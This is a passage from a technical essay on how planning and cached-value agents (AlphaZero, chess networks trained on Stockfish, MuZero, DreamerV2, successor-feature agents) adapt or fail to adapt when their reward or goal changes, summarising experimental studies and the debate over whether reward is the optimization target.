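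The network is a cache, but a cache can keep an agent pursuing an old goal. Overtrained rats also seem to rely on one, and it keeps them pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Branwen's argument is about what the search would do with unlimited simulations. With only 100 simulations in the middle of a game, the cached estimates decide almost everything, so the search would continue to pursue the old goal after the goal was reversed.

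Branwen also points out that Go and chess programs, when ahead, give up territory or pieces to make victory safer. This shows that they aim to win rather than to win by a large margin. It does not show that the search gets this aim from the reward itself. The value head learned from wins and losses, so its stored estimates would lead to the same sacrifices.

Ordinary games cannot settle the dispute, because winning and receiving reward are the same event. Turner's earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, separates them by defining a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner later specified that the essay covers policy gradient methods without a world model, so its arguments do not automatically extend to AlphaZero, but the definition still applies. If the task is to checkmate the opponent,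 the reversed score puts task and reward in conflict.

By this test, the answer changes during a single game. A frozen network with a few hundred simulations would probably play most of the game for the old goal. Once its search could reach the end of most lines, it would play for the new reward. Turner's description fits the first stage and Branwen's fits the second.

Another commenter similarly argued that AlphaGo-style agents combine a search that maximizes reward directly with heuristics distilled from that search. Turner agreed with several of the commenter's points and accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, does maximize reward.

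The answer also depends on whether "the system" includes further training. Branwen wrote that the reward eventually corrects the network's estimates, which is plausible while the program keeps playing and learning under the new scoring. Once training stops, the program can correct those estimates only through search. In a separate discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Branwen accepts that an outer training process may be too slow to override what it has produced, or may no longer exist.

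Branwen gives an example there of a frozen network that adapts. A simple network that learned to choose the left of two options will keep choosing it after the rewards swap. A network with memory that receives its recent rewards as input, and that trained through many such swaps, can change its choice after a few failures without any change to its weights. AlphaZero's network receives the position, a short history of earlier positions and some information about the rules, but no recent rewards, so it produces the same estimate for the same position even if the scoring changes.

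The search must therefore supply any immediate correction, and it can do so only where it obtains the reward itself. The earlier program AlphaGo combined the value estimate with random games played out to the end. AlphaZero does not, although another answer in that discussion says it does. If a program gave equal weight to both, and the random games from a position used to average +0.8, reversing the score would change their average to −0.8 while the value head stayed at +0.8, so the position's estimate would immediately drop to 0. Without random games, AlphaZero gets the true score only when its own tree reaches the end of a game. In MuZero, a later program that learns its own model of the game, even the end of the game is a learned prediction.

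Deeper search alone is therefore not enough to adapt the program to a new goal. A search that always stopped at the value head's estimates would not use the new score at any depth, and searching deeper could make the program better at achieving the old goal.

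## Chess networks trained on an engine's moves or on its evaluations

AlphaZero's policy and value heads learn from different targets but share one network, so comparing them does not show which target is better to store. Ruoss and colleagues tested this more directly. They used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches before it moves, to analyse positions from human games on Lichess, then trained separate networks of the same design to predict the engine's best moves, state values or action values. The networks play without search, so their strength depends on how much of Stockfish's search they have stored.

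### Turning a prediction into a move

Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning from each position, which gave the state value. It spent another 50 milliseconds on each legal move to get the action values, and the move with the highest value was taken as the best move.

| The network predicts | How the program picks a move | What the rules have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | Takes the legal move with the highest probability | A list of legal moves |
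| Action values | Rates every legal move and takes the highest | A list of legal moves |
| State values | Rates the position after every legal move and takes the one that is worst for the opponent | A list of legal moves, and the position each one leads to |

The best-move network hardly needs the list of legal moves. When Ruoss and colleagues let it choose among all 1,968 moves in its vocabulary, its first choice was legal in 99.5 per cent of test positions. The action-value network's first choice was legal in 0.5 per cent, because its training examples included only legal moves and its ratings of illegal ones were never corrected. The state-value network, like any store of state values, needs a one-step world model to choose a move.

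As with AlphaZero's two heads, the best-move network runs once per move and the other two run once for each legal move.

### More data or better data

In the main comparison, all three networks had 9 million parameters and learned from the same million games. The Elo columns show each network's lead over the best-move network in two separate tournaments.

| Trained on | Puzzles solved | Chose Stockfish's best move | Elo lead, same games | Elo lead, same number of data points |
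|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |
| State values | 77.5% | 58.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Action values | 83.3% | 63.0% | 492 | 252 |

The state-value network chose Stockfish's move only slightly more often than the best-move network, yet it was 257 Elo points stronger. The best-move network probably made worse mistakes. Its ranking of all the legal moves was also less like Stockfish's, with a rank correlation of 0.116, compared with 0.215 for the state-value network.

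A million games gave about 55 million best moves or state values, but 1.6 billion action values, because a position has about 29 legal moves on average. Ruoss and colleagues therefore trained all three networks again on 40 million data points each. The action-value network no longer had an advantage over the state-value network, and its lead over the best-move network fell from 492 points to 252, so roughly half of the original lead came from having more data.

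Ruoss and colleagues think the other half arises mainly because a best-move label discards everything Stockfish computed about the other moves. A lack of computation does not explain it, since finding each best move took about 29 evaluations and each state value took only one.

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The push on each move's logit is the target probability minus the network's probability, as in AlphaZero's policy head.

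| Move | Chance of winning | Network's probability | Push if the target is the best move | Push if the target is 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| B | 61% | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| C | 12% | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

Although move B is nearly as good as A and C is a blunder, training on the best move pushes B down twice as hard as C. A graded target pushes down only the blunder. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. The extra computation during play could also contribute to the gap. Seeing the next position probably doesn't explain it, because the action-value network does equally well without seeing that position.

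A newer network gives some support to using a graded target. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on the full distribution of moves from Leela Chess Zero's searches and on the results of the games. The network reached 2374 Elo and solved 93.5 per cent of puzzles when it played from its policy output, compared with 2466 Elo and 97.2 per cent when it played from its value output. This 92-point Elo gap is much smaller than the one Ruoss and colleagues found.

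However, the two studies also differ in network design, size and teacher. AlphaZero's policy head learned from full distributions too, but it was 215 points weaker than the value head, so a graded target does not guarantee a small gap. Ruoss and colleagues have released action values for every legal move, so researchers could easily set up a controlled test by turning these into graded targets and training the same network on them.

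Even the best of these networks does not store all of Stockfish's search. The largest, with 270 million parameters, was trained on Stockfish's action values from ten million games and reached 2299 Elo in a tournament where Stockfish reached 2711.

### Winning positions without a plan

When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a win percentage. Ruoss and colleagues converted these reports to 100 per cent, however long the mate would take. Their value networks also sort win percentages into 128 bins, so in a very strong position several moves can share the top bin.

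In one game, the 9-million-parameter network could force mate in three moves with one knight check or in five with another, and it played the slower one. That move still wins if the player follows it up correctly, but the network has no record of the plan it has started. On the next move it may again give several winning moves equal values and switch to a different plan. Ruoss and colleagues report that their program sometimes drew or even lost such games, because small chances of a mistake add up as the game goes on.

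A value of 100 per cent means that the position is won if the player goes on to finish the game. A program that chooses moves only by this value can go from one won position to another without getting closer to mate, and each move can still be correct according to the stored values.

Discounting would help to distinguish faster wins from slower ones. With γ = 0.99 for each of the player's moves, mate on the third move is worth 0.98 and mate on the fifth is worth 0.96. But the network would have to predict values to within about two percentage points, and it might choose a quick win over a slightly safer slow one.

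Ruoss and colleagues solved the problem by adding search back. If both the network and Stockfish gave each of the network's top five moves a more than 99 per cent chance of winning, the program played whichever of them Stockfish rated highest. The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on Lichess partly because Stockfish helped it finish won games.

A stored policy could follow a plan more consistently, because the move it stores for each position can be the next step of the same mate. But the best-move network lacked this advantage. Its labels came from the same action values, and Ruoss and colleagues broke ties arbitrarily, so the training data didn't contain the plan.

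Policies trained on search visits can retain more. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes a Leela network's output in an endgame where one of the 24 legal moves is checkmate. The value head rates a win as almost certain, but the policy head still distinguishes between moves, giving 68.7 per cent to the mate and 26.6 per cent to a check that does not end the game.

Another approach is to train on the engine's plan. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a network that learns Stockfish's best move together with the positions and moves that follow it. Training the network to predict the whole sequence directly failed and made it worse at predicting the next move. The researchers then used diffusion, in which the network fills in the sequence over repeated passes.

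### Why negated values do not produce a good loser

If the goal changes to getting checkmated, a programmer might reuse the action-value network by always playing the legal move with the lowest value. Against an opponent who still wants to win, the program would often lose quickly because it would give away its pieces. But it would not find the best ways to lose, because the network's values, like AlphaZero's negated values, would still describe games in which both sides play to win.

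For example, suppose move A lets the player choose next turn between a position with a 90 per cent chance of winning and one that is certain to lose. Move B leads to a choice between positions with 40 and 30 per cent chances of winning. In this simplified example, there are no draws, the opponent's replies are fixed, and the percentages describe how the game will go after those choices.

| | Move A | Move B |
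|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning after the next choice | 90% or 0% | 40% or 30% |
| Stored value, for a player who wants to win | 90% | 40% |
| Best chance of losing | 100% | 70% |

When the goal changes to losing, negating the stored values makes B look better than A, even though A allows a certain loss. A's stored value is 90, the larger of 90 and 0, but a player who wants to lose needs the 0. Negating 90 does not recover it, so the network fails this policy revaluation.

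If both players now want to lose, the values are also wrong because the opponent would no longer take a free queen or deliver checkmate.

The other two networks do no better. The state-value network relies on the same assumptions. The best-move network has no values to negate, and the move it gives the lowest probability is just one that Stockfish would almost never play.

Stored values can lead to the wrong move even when the goal stays the same, if a different player finishes the game. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) trained a network on human games to predict how players of different ratings move and how their games end. In simulations, they replaced one move with either Stockfish's choice or the move that would work best if a human continued. Simulated players won more often with the second kind of move, by over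 2 percentage points at a rating of 800 but only about 0.3 points at 2400, where players move more like Stockfish.

The same network supplied the values and the simulated players, which could have favoured the second method. Narayanan and colleagues therefore also had 20 people play 600 games from positions where they expected a large difference. For players rated below 2000, the moves chosen for human play did significantly better than Stockfish's. Stronger players showed no difference.

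### Strength is not flexibility

Ruoss and colleagues measured how well their networks pursue the ordinary goal of chess, so their ranking of action values, state values and best moves does not measure how well each would adapt to a new goal. Like AlphaZero's network, these networks receive no information about a change in scoring, so their predictions would stay the same.

The researchers did test unfamiliar starting positions using Fischer random chess, in which the goal is unchanged but the back-row pieces start in a random arrangement. The 9-million-parameter action-value network dropped from about 2054 to 1539 Elo against other programs. The researchers did not test the other two kinds of network, so the result doesn't show which kind performs best in new positions.

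A network can also improve on one test of a goal while getting worse on another test of the same goal. Miłosz and colleagues trained a strong Leela network further on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo points. Puzzle scores are therefore an unreliable guide even to ordinary playing strength.

### Lookahead inside the network

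A network that runs without a search program might still work out future moves internally, and Ruoss and colleagues found some indirect evidence of this. Among networks with the same number of parameters, one with 2 layers solved 54.7 per cent of puzzles and one with 16 layers solved 81.3 per cent, though one with 32 layers did no better. More layers could allow more steps of lookahead, but they could also help in other ways.

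In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internal computation of a 15-layer Leela network, which keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough to solve them.

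They first made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, then copied one square's activations from the changed position into the network's computation for the original. If the square mattered, the correct move should become less likely. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply mattered far more than most others. Replacing its activations in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

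The researchers also found a connection that carried information from this future square back to the square of the first move. They trained a simple readout on the network's activations to predict the square where the player's second move would end, and it was 92 per cent accurate. The same readout reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

These results show lookahead along one line of play, in puzzles selected to require it, but not that the network compares several lines, as search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported that the network processes alternative sequences of moves, and information up to seven moves ahead, though how it does this varies greatly between positions.

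In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features supported each candidate move in a newer Leela network. The sets of features behind its top two moves overlapped by only 7 per cent on average. The network may be evaluating the moves in parallel, but it could also be applying a different rule of thumb to each. In one of their examples, the network's computation included lookahead.

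The result of this lookahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that each layer of the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would choose. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer had the correct move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of lookahead on these puzzles, but its last layers shifted towards safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

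Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. The policy head therefore did not copy its mistakes from the search it was trained to imitate. The network seems to have favoured cautious moves, which are usually good in chess, even in positions where they were wrong.

The value head of the same network gave a higher value to the position after the correct move in 97 per cent of these puzzles. This may help explain why value outputs do better than policy outputs on puzzles. But the researchers had selected puzzles where the policy head failed, so the figure does not show how often the value head fails where the policy head succeeds.

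More training can correct some of these mistakes. Miłosz and colleagues point out that Leela's policy head learns to imitate a search, which is not quite the same as learning to play without one. They had a Leela network play against itself without search and trained it on the value head's estimates and the game results. In their best versions, its puzzle accuracy rose by about one percentage point and its strength by roughly 12 to 17 Elo points. The correct move had been the original network's second choice in 71 per cent of the puzzles it failed, and in most of the puzzles the retrained network newly solved.

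All these studies of lookahead used Leela networks, in which the same layers feed a policy head and a value head. Researchers have therefore found lookahead in networks that output moves, but they have not yet shown it in a network trained only on moves or only on values. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the networks of Ruoss and colleagues may also have learned lookahead, because their design and strength are similar to Leela's.

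Internal lookahead alone would not help such a network adapt to a reversed score, because it computes lines of play that were good under the old scoring. The experiment on cautious play shows that researchers can change some of a network's preferences without retraining it, but no one has tested whether they could make its lookahead serve the opposite goal in this way.

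## MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 after a local change in reward

Researchers have changed the rewards of some programs that plan, though nobody seems to have reversed the score of a trained chess program. MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn a world model from experience instead of being given the rules. All three adapted poorly, for partly different reasons, when researchers changed a single reward.

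### The Local Change Adaptation test

*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) turned the revaluation experiments of neuroscience into a test for machines, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, far apart. In the first phase, the reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2, and the agent trains until its behaviour settles. In the second phase, the reward at T1 drops to 1, and the agent starts every episode close to T1, behind a one-way boundary, so it ends up at T1 whatever it does. It receives the new reward many times but never revisits the rest of the environment. The researchers then place it roughly halfway between the end points and see where it goes.

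T2 is now the better destination from almost everywhere. In the grid world where van Seijen and colleagues first tried the test, γ was 0.97, so a reward lost half its value in about 23 steps. Before the change, the agent should have gone to T1 unless T1 was at least 23 steps further away than T2. After the change, the same rule applies with T1 and T2 swapped. The grid was only 25 squares long, so few squares were exceptions.

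Although only a reward changes, this test is harder than adjusting to a devalued food. It is a policy revaluation because the agent has to make a new choice on every square from the middle to T2. A predictive map of the agent's trained habits would therefore fail it.

The researchers scored agents in a third phase, in which training could start anywhere. At regular intervals they paused training and recorded the share of attempts, f, that reached T2 in time. An agent's regret is the sum of 1 − f over these checks, multiplied by the number of training steps between checks. An agent that heads for T2 from the start has a regret of 0. In the grid world, a learner that recomputed all its values from a one-step world model had a regret of 0, even when it learned its model ten times more slowly. Sarsa, a temporal-difference method that learns action values without a model, had a regret of 14,920.

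### MuZero on Mountain Car

MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, guided by a cached policy and cached state values, but it uses a learned model. Its network turns recent observations into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state for each action.

Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a cart with a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom, where the cart had to come almost to rest. Near the top, every action pushed the cart towards T1.

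With its best settings, MuZero had a regret of 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. Five other combinations of settings gave regrets between 2,460 and 6,120. MuZero had set records on Atari video games, so its difficulty with such a simple task was surprising. Raising the number of simulations per step from 50 to 100 made little difference.

The distances involved may explain why. The cart needed 80 to 120 steps to get from the test area to an end point. If each simulation adds one state to the tree, as in AlphaZero, 50 simulations can reach at most 50 steps ahead, and only if they all follow a single line. A search from the test area would then always have stopped at cached values before it reached T1 or T2.

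In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) argue against reading MuZero's lower regret as partial success. Agents build up regret in the third phase, when they can visit the whole environment again and correct themselves by ordinary learning. An agent might therefore have low regret because it explores well, with no help from its world model. For this reason, Wan and colleagues distinguished only between zero regret and more than zero. In their version of the test, an agent passes if it comes close to the best possible return in both the first and second phases.

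### Three learners with world models

To find out why an agent with a world model might fail, Wan and colleagues built three simple learners for the grid world. Each had a model and a table of state values, and chose actions by using the model to look ahead to those values. At every time step, it also used the model to update one stored value.

| The model predicts | The learner updates the value of | First task | After the change at T1 |
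|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | A random place | Learned | **Adapted** |
| One step ahead | The place where it is now | Learned | Failed |
| Two steps ahead | A random place | Learned | Failed |

All three learned the first task about equally fast, so the usual measure of progress, how quickly a program learns a single task, would not have distinguished them.

A small example shows what goes wrong when a learner updates only the place where it is. Suppose a corridor runs from T1 through Z, A, B and C to a distant T2, and Z lies behind the one-way boundary. With γ = 0.97 and no random moves, the stored values are:

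| | Z | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first phase | 4 | 3.88 | 3.76 | 3.65 |
| After the second phase | 1 | 3.88 | 3.76 | 3.65 |

At A, the learner compares 1 at Z with 3.76 at B and walks away from T1. At B, it compares 3.88 at A with 3.65 at C and walks back, so it keeps moving between A and B and collects no reward.

The two failing learners did mostly move back and forth in the experiment, and they earned less than Sarsa, which still went to T1 and collected the reward of 1. Propagating the reward change to only some of the other states was worse than not propagating it at all.

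The learner that updates random places avoids this because it keeps recomputing A, B and C from their neighbours. Nothing supports their old values any more, so each round of updates shrinks them by 3 per cent, until they fall below the values leading back from T2. Replay in Dyna is the same process. The second phase lasted 50,000 steps, which allows about 500 updates for each square of a 100-square grid.

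MuZero has a fault similar to the one in the corridor. It keeps past experience in a replay memory, along with the value that its search computed for each state at the time. When it later trains its value network, the target for a state is the sum of the rewards that followed and one of these stored values. For places far from T1, the stored values date from before the change, and replay keeps training the network on them until MuZero visits those places again. Wan and colleagues believe that this partly explains its poor result.

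The learner with the two-step model fails for another reason. Its position two steps after an action depends on what it does at the second step, and it learned to predict that position while it was heading for T1. At B, its model therefore predicts that if it steps towards C, it will be back at B after the second step. The model contains the old policy as well as information about the environment, as a predictive map does.

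Van Seijen and colleagues had already measured the effect of looking further ahead in this way. Their learners all updated only the current place.

| The model predicts | Regret when starting untrained | Regret after the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two steps ahead | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| Five steps ahead | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Longer predictions helped an untrained learner and hurt one that had to adapt. With five-step predictions, the earlier training brought no benefit at all.

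### Old rewards in the replay memory

PlaNet and DreamerV2 both learn world models from images, but only DreamerV2 distils its model into a cached policy and values. Before each action, PlaNet samples many possible sequences of actions, uses its model to predict the rewards, and then samples again around the best sequences. Because it searches afresh each time, it should respond to a new reward as soon as its model predicts it. DreamerV2 does its planning during training. It simulates futures in its model, uses them to train a value estimate and a policy (called the actor), and then acts from the policy without searching.

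The 2020 study could not assess PlaNet because it failed to learn Mountain Car. Wan and colleagues chose an easier task for PlaNet and DreamerV2, in which a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target and hold it there. Both programs received images of the arm measuring 64 by 64 pixels. The two targets were in opposite corners, with a one-way boundary around the one whose reward would fall. DreamerV2 trained for 1 million steps before the change and then 500,000 near the changed target, while PlaNet trained for 300,000 and then 250,000.

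Neither program adapted. Both train their models on samples from a large replay memory. After the change, this memory still holds many visits to T1 with the old reward of 4. In a later version of the experiment, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, so T1 still looked better than T2. If a model predicts the average reward in its samples, its prediction for T1 falls below 2 only when more than two thirds of the samples from T1 are new.

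Wan and colleagues also tried emptying the memory when the reward changed and refilling it with 50 episodes of random movement. DreamerV2 then predicted the reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions everywhere else became completely wrong. Neural networks trained on only one region tend to overwrite what they learned about others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A larger memory reduces this forgetting but also preserves the old reward.

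When the old memory was kept, no setting of either program got above 80 per cent of the best return, even in the third phase, when training again covered the whole area. DreamerV2 still kept going to the worse target after much longer training.

Experiments with a simpler agent show that this dilemma comes from how neural networks generalize. Wan and colleagues modified a Dyna agent in which learning about one situation affects predictions for only a few similar ones. The modified agent adapted on Mountain Car, even when half of its moves were random, but a version with neural networks did not adapt at any memory size they tried.

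### Forgetting only what has changed

The obvious fix is to delete old experience only near the place where new experience comes in. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) did this in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. They trained a network to judge which situations are only a few actions apart. When a new sample arrives and its neighbourhood in the memory is full, the program deletes the oldest sample there. Stored visits to T1 with a reward of 4 soon disappear, while samples from distant places stay.

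This made a neural-network Dyna agent adapt on Mountain Car and on a small grid world shown as images. On Mountain Car, the agent kept about 30,000 samples, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary memory. In the grid world, the agents with the largest ordinary memories reached nearly the best return for a time, then got worse as the useful old samples dropped out of memory. They would have passed a single test given at the right moment.

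PlaNet and DreamerV2 need whole sequences of experience to train on, so Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the sequences and blanked out the rewards that were due for deletion. Both programs then came close to the best return in the arm task, and DreamerV2's prediction for T1 fell to about 1. DreamerV2 also adapted when the targets moved from one episode to the next.

The researchers did not have to change how PlaNet or DreamerV2 plans. PlaNet searched with a corrected model, and DreamerV2 used its corrected model to retrain its actor during the second phase. DreamerV2 could adapt only because its training never stopped, since correcting the reward model would not have changed a frozen actor's behavior.

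Local forgetting would probably not be enough for MuZero, because it would keep the samples from distant places and the outdated values that MuZero stores with them. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also caution that DreamerV2's planning might need to change too for tasks with longer routes, since the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made two harder versions of the test. In one, all rewards were noisy. In the other, the area around T1 also became slippery after the change, so the agent's moves there failed a fifth of the time. Their own agents divided the environment into regions with similar rewards and kept a separate reward predictor for each. When an unfamiliar reward appeared in a region, the agent cleared the old samples for that region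 and retrained only that region's predictor. Versions of Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer built this way adapted in every test, and did so faster than versions with local forgetting.

The design suits the test unusually well, because the environment has two rewarded regions and the rest gives no reward on average. The agents found exactly these three regions in every run. The slippery ground also does little to test how agents handle changed routes. An agent near T1 can't leave whatever it does, so slipping delays its arrival but doesn't change which end point it should have chosen before entering that area.

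### Newer agents

No published study appears to have repeated the Local Change Adaptation test on newer agents such as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. The 2024 experiments took their Dreamer baseline and settings from the 2023 study, which used DreamerV2. Whether the newer agents would fail in the same way is unknown, although they also train their models on replayed experience.

The closest test changes the agent's body instead of its rewards. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) halved the motor strength of a simulated walking robot while DreamerV3 was learning to control it. They compared a replay memory of up to a million steps with one that held only the latest 10,000.

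| Motors | Average return, full memory | Average return, recent memory only |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently at half strength | 177 | **323** |
| Alternating between full and half strength | **481** | 290 |
| Always at full strength | **936** | 735 |

Old experience therefore still hinders DreamerV3 after a lasting change, and discarding it is harmful if the old conditions return. But the weakened motors affected the robot wherever it went, so it never had to infer the change's effects in places it had not revisited.

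*EVOKE* (2026) tested language agents on pairs of goals that called for different actions in the same situation, with the same history and available actions. The starting policy chose correctly for both goals in only 19.5 per cent of 812 pairs, and in more than half of its errors it took the action that suited the other goal. Further training reduced such errors to 6.4 per cent of decisions. These agents were told each goal, whereas an agent in the Local Change Adaptation test has to notice for itself that something has changed.

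*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) gives more direct evidence about the role of the cache. Nijjer trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in turn and never deleted any experience. On one of the earlier tasks, the agent's average return fell to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, where 0.6 counted as a pass. Yet its world model still distinguished rewarded from unrewarded steps in that task as well as it ever had. This can happen because the parts of a Dreamer agent learn from different signals, as *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out. The world model learns from recorded data, the value estimate from its own prediction errors, and the actor from the value estimate.

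Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the actor, on imagined attempts at the lost task. DreamerV3's usual training method did not reliably restore the skill in any of the three runs. Training the actor to copy the best quarter of its imagined attempts, as scored by the world model and value estimate, restored it in all three. The world model had therefore contained the information the agent needed for the task, and the failure was in distilling that information into actions.

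The evidence is limited because it comes from three runs with a small agent, which had lost an old goal rather than missed a new one. But DreamerV3 chooses actions with its actor, and MuZero's search ends in stored values, so even with an accurate world model, neither can respond to a new goal while the actor or stored values are out of date. PlaNet has neither an actor nor stored values. It failed because its model still predicted the old reward, and its search went to the right target once local forgetting had corrected the model.

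## Agents that store predictions and take the goal as an input

A cache can stay useful when the goal changes if the agent stores predictions that leave the goal out, or if it is trained on many goals and told which one applies. Either way, the goal becomes an input, so changing it requires no retraining.

### Successor features

A successor representation has an entry for every place, which is impractical for a robot that never meets exactly the same situation twice. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced places with features, which are measurable properties of a step, such as how much food or water it brings. The reward for a step is then a weighted sum of its features:

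r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … = φ · w

Here φ is the list of features, and the weights w describe the goal by giving the importance of each feature. The agent learns ψ(s,a), the discounted total of each feature that it expects after taking action a in situation s and then following its policy. These totals are the successor features, and they give the action value directly:

Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w

Each total obeys a Bellman equation with the feature in place of the reward, so temporal-difference learning can train it.

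Suppose an animal at a fork has stored predictions of how much food and water it will find along each path. It weights food at 1 and water at 0.2 when it is hungry, and the reverse when it is thirsty.

| Path | Expected food | Expected water | Value when hungry | Value when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 2 | **8.4** | 3.6 |
| Right | 3 | 6 | 4.2 | **6.6** |

When the animal becomes thirsty, it switches from left to right at once, without any new experience of either path.

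If nobody gives the agent the weights, it can estimate them by ordinary regression from the rewards it receives. This is much easier than relearning values, because there are only as many weights as features. But the agent can adapt only to goals that its features can describe. If the food on the left turns out to be poisonous and no feature records poison, changing the weights will not help the agent tell poisonous food from safe food.

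### Choosing among several stored policies

Successor features, like the predictive map, depend on a policy. In the example from the first section, a learner that habitually goes from A to X would therefore still ignore Y when the reward at Y rises to 10.

Barreto and colleagues' remedy is to store successor features for several policies, for instance one for each goal the agent has trained on. When the goal changes, the agent uses the new weights to work out what each action is worth under each stored policy. It then takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

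π(s) = the action a that maximizes [max over i of ψᵢ(s,a) · w]

This method is called generalized policy improvement. The agent repeats the calculation in every situation, so it can follow one stored policy for a while and then switch to another.

Suppose the learner at Start has one stored policy that goes Left and another that goes Right, and both go to X from A. When Y rises to 10, Left is still worth 4 under both policies and Right is worth 5, so the learner goes Right. If it had also stored a policy that goes from A to Y, perhaps learned when Y was the best place, Left would be worth 10 under that policy and the learner would correctly go Left.

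The method guarantees that the agent does at least as well, from every situation, as the best of its stored policies. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the agent may fall short of that level by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). The learner without a policy for Y misses the 10 and earns only 5, but it still satisfies the guarantee because neither of its stored policies would earn more than 5 from Start.

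If the learner had started at A, it would have found Y, because one action there leads straight to the reward. Generalized policy improvement can therefore find behaviour that departs from the stored policies by one step. Reaching Y from Start takes two steps, however, and after Left, no stored policy takes the second. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* uses this limitation to distinguish people who try old solutions on a new task from people who consider every possible solution.

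A second guarantee compares the agent with the best possible policy for the new goal. The most it can lose is

[2/(1 − γ)] × (φ_max × distance + ε)

where φ_max is the largest possible length of the feature vector, and "distance" is how far the new weights are from those of the nearest goal for which the agent has stored an optimal policy. For example, let γ be 0.9, let the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, and suppose that rewards are never negative and stored values are exact. The total reward then cannot exceed 10. If the nearest goal is 0.1 away, the agent loses at most 2. If it is 0.5 away, the limit is 10 and the guarantee is empty. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends such guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express exactly.

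Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated space of four rooms containing three classes of objects. The rewards for the objects changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. Their agent earned on average more than twice as much reward as an agent that reused old policies in another way, which in turn earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated arm trained on 4 targets also improved at reaching 8 others. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the researchers had already described the future goals to the agent.

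### Separate values for food, water and salt

The brain may do something similar with cached values. In the model that *Reward Bases* proposes, an animal learns a separate state value for each kind of reward and combines them according to its current needs:

V(s) = sum over i of mᵢVᵢ(s)

Vᵢ(s) is the expected total of one kind of reward, such as food, and mᵢ is how much the animal currently needs it. Each value has its own reward prediction error. The values are in effect successor features, where each feature is a kind of reward. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of reward, the model stored 108 numbers and performed about as well as a successor representation, which stored 1,296.

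The model can explain an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled sweet juice and another signalled very salty water, which they disliked. Experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a condition the rats had never been in, and they immediately approached the salt lever. A single cached value for that lever would have stayed low until the rats tasted the salt again. If the rats store a separate record of expected salt, only the weight on salt has to change, but this explanation works only if they keep that record even while they dislike salt. Search or a successor representation could also produce this change in behaviour.

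If the model is right, different dopamine neurons should favour different kinds of reward. The researchers reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that received juice or banana. In 7 neurons, the response to a reward's value depended significantly on the kind of reward. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the reward labels produced as many such neurons. Most neurons responded to a mixture of both kinds, but simulations showed that mixed signals can still train the separate values. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from only one monkey.

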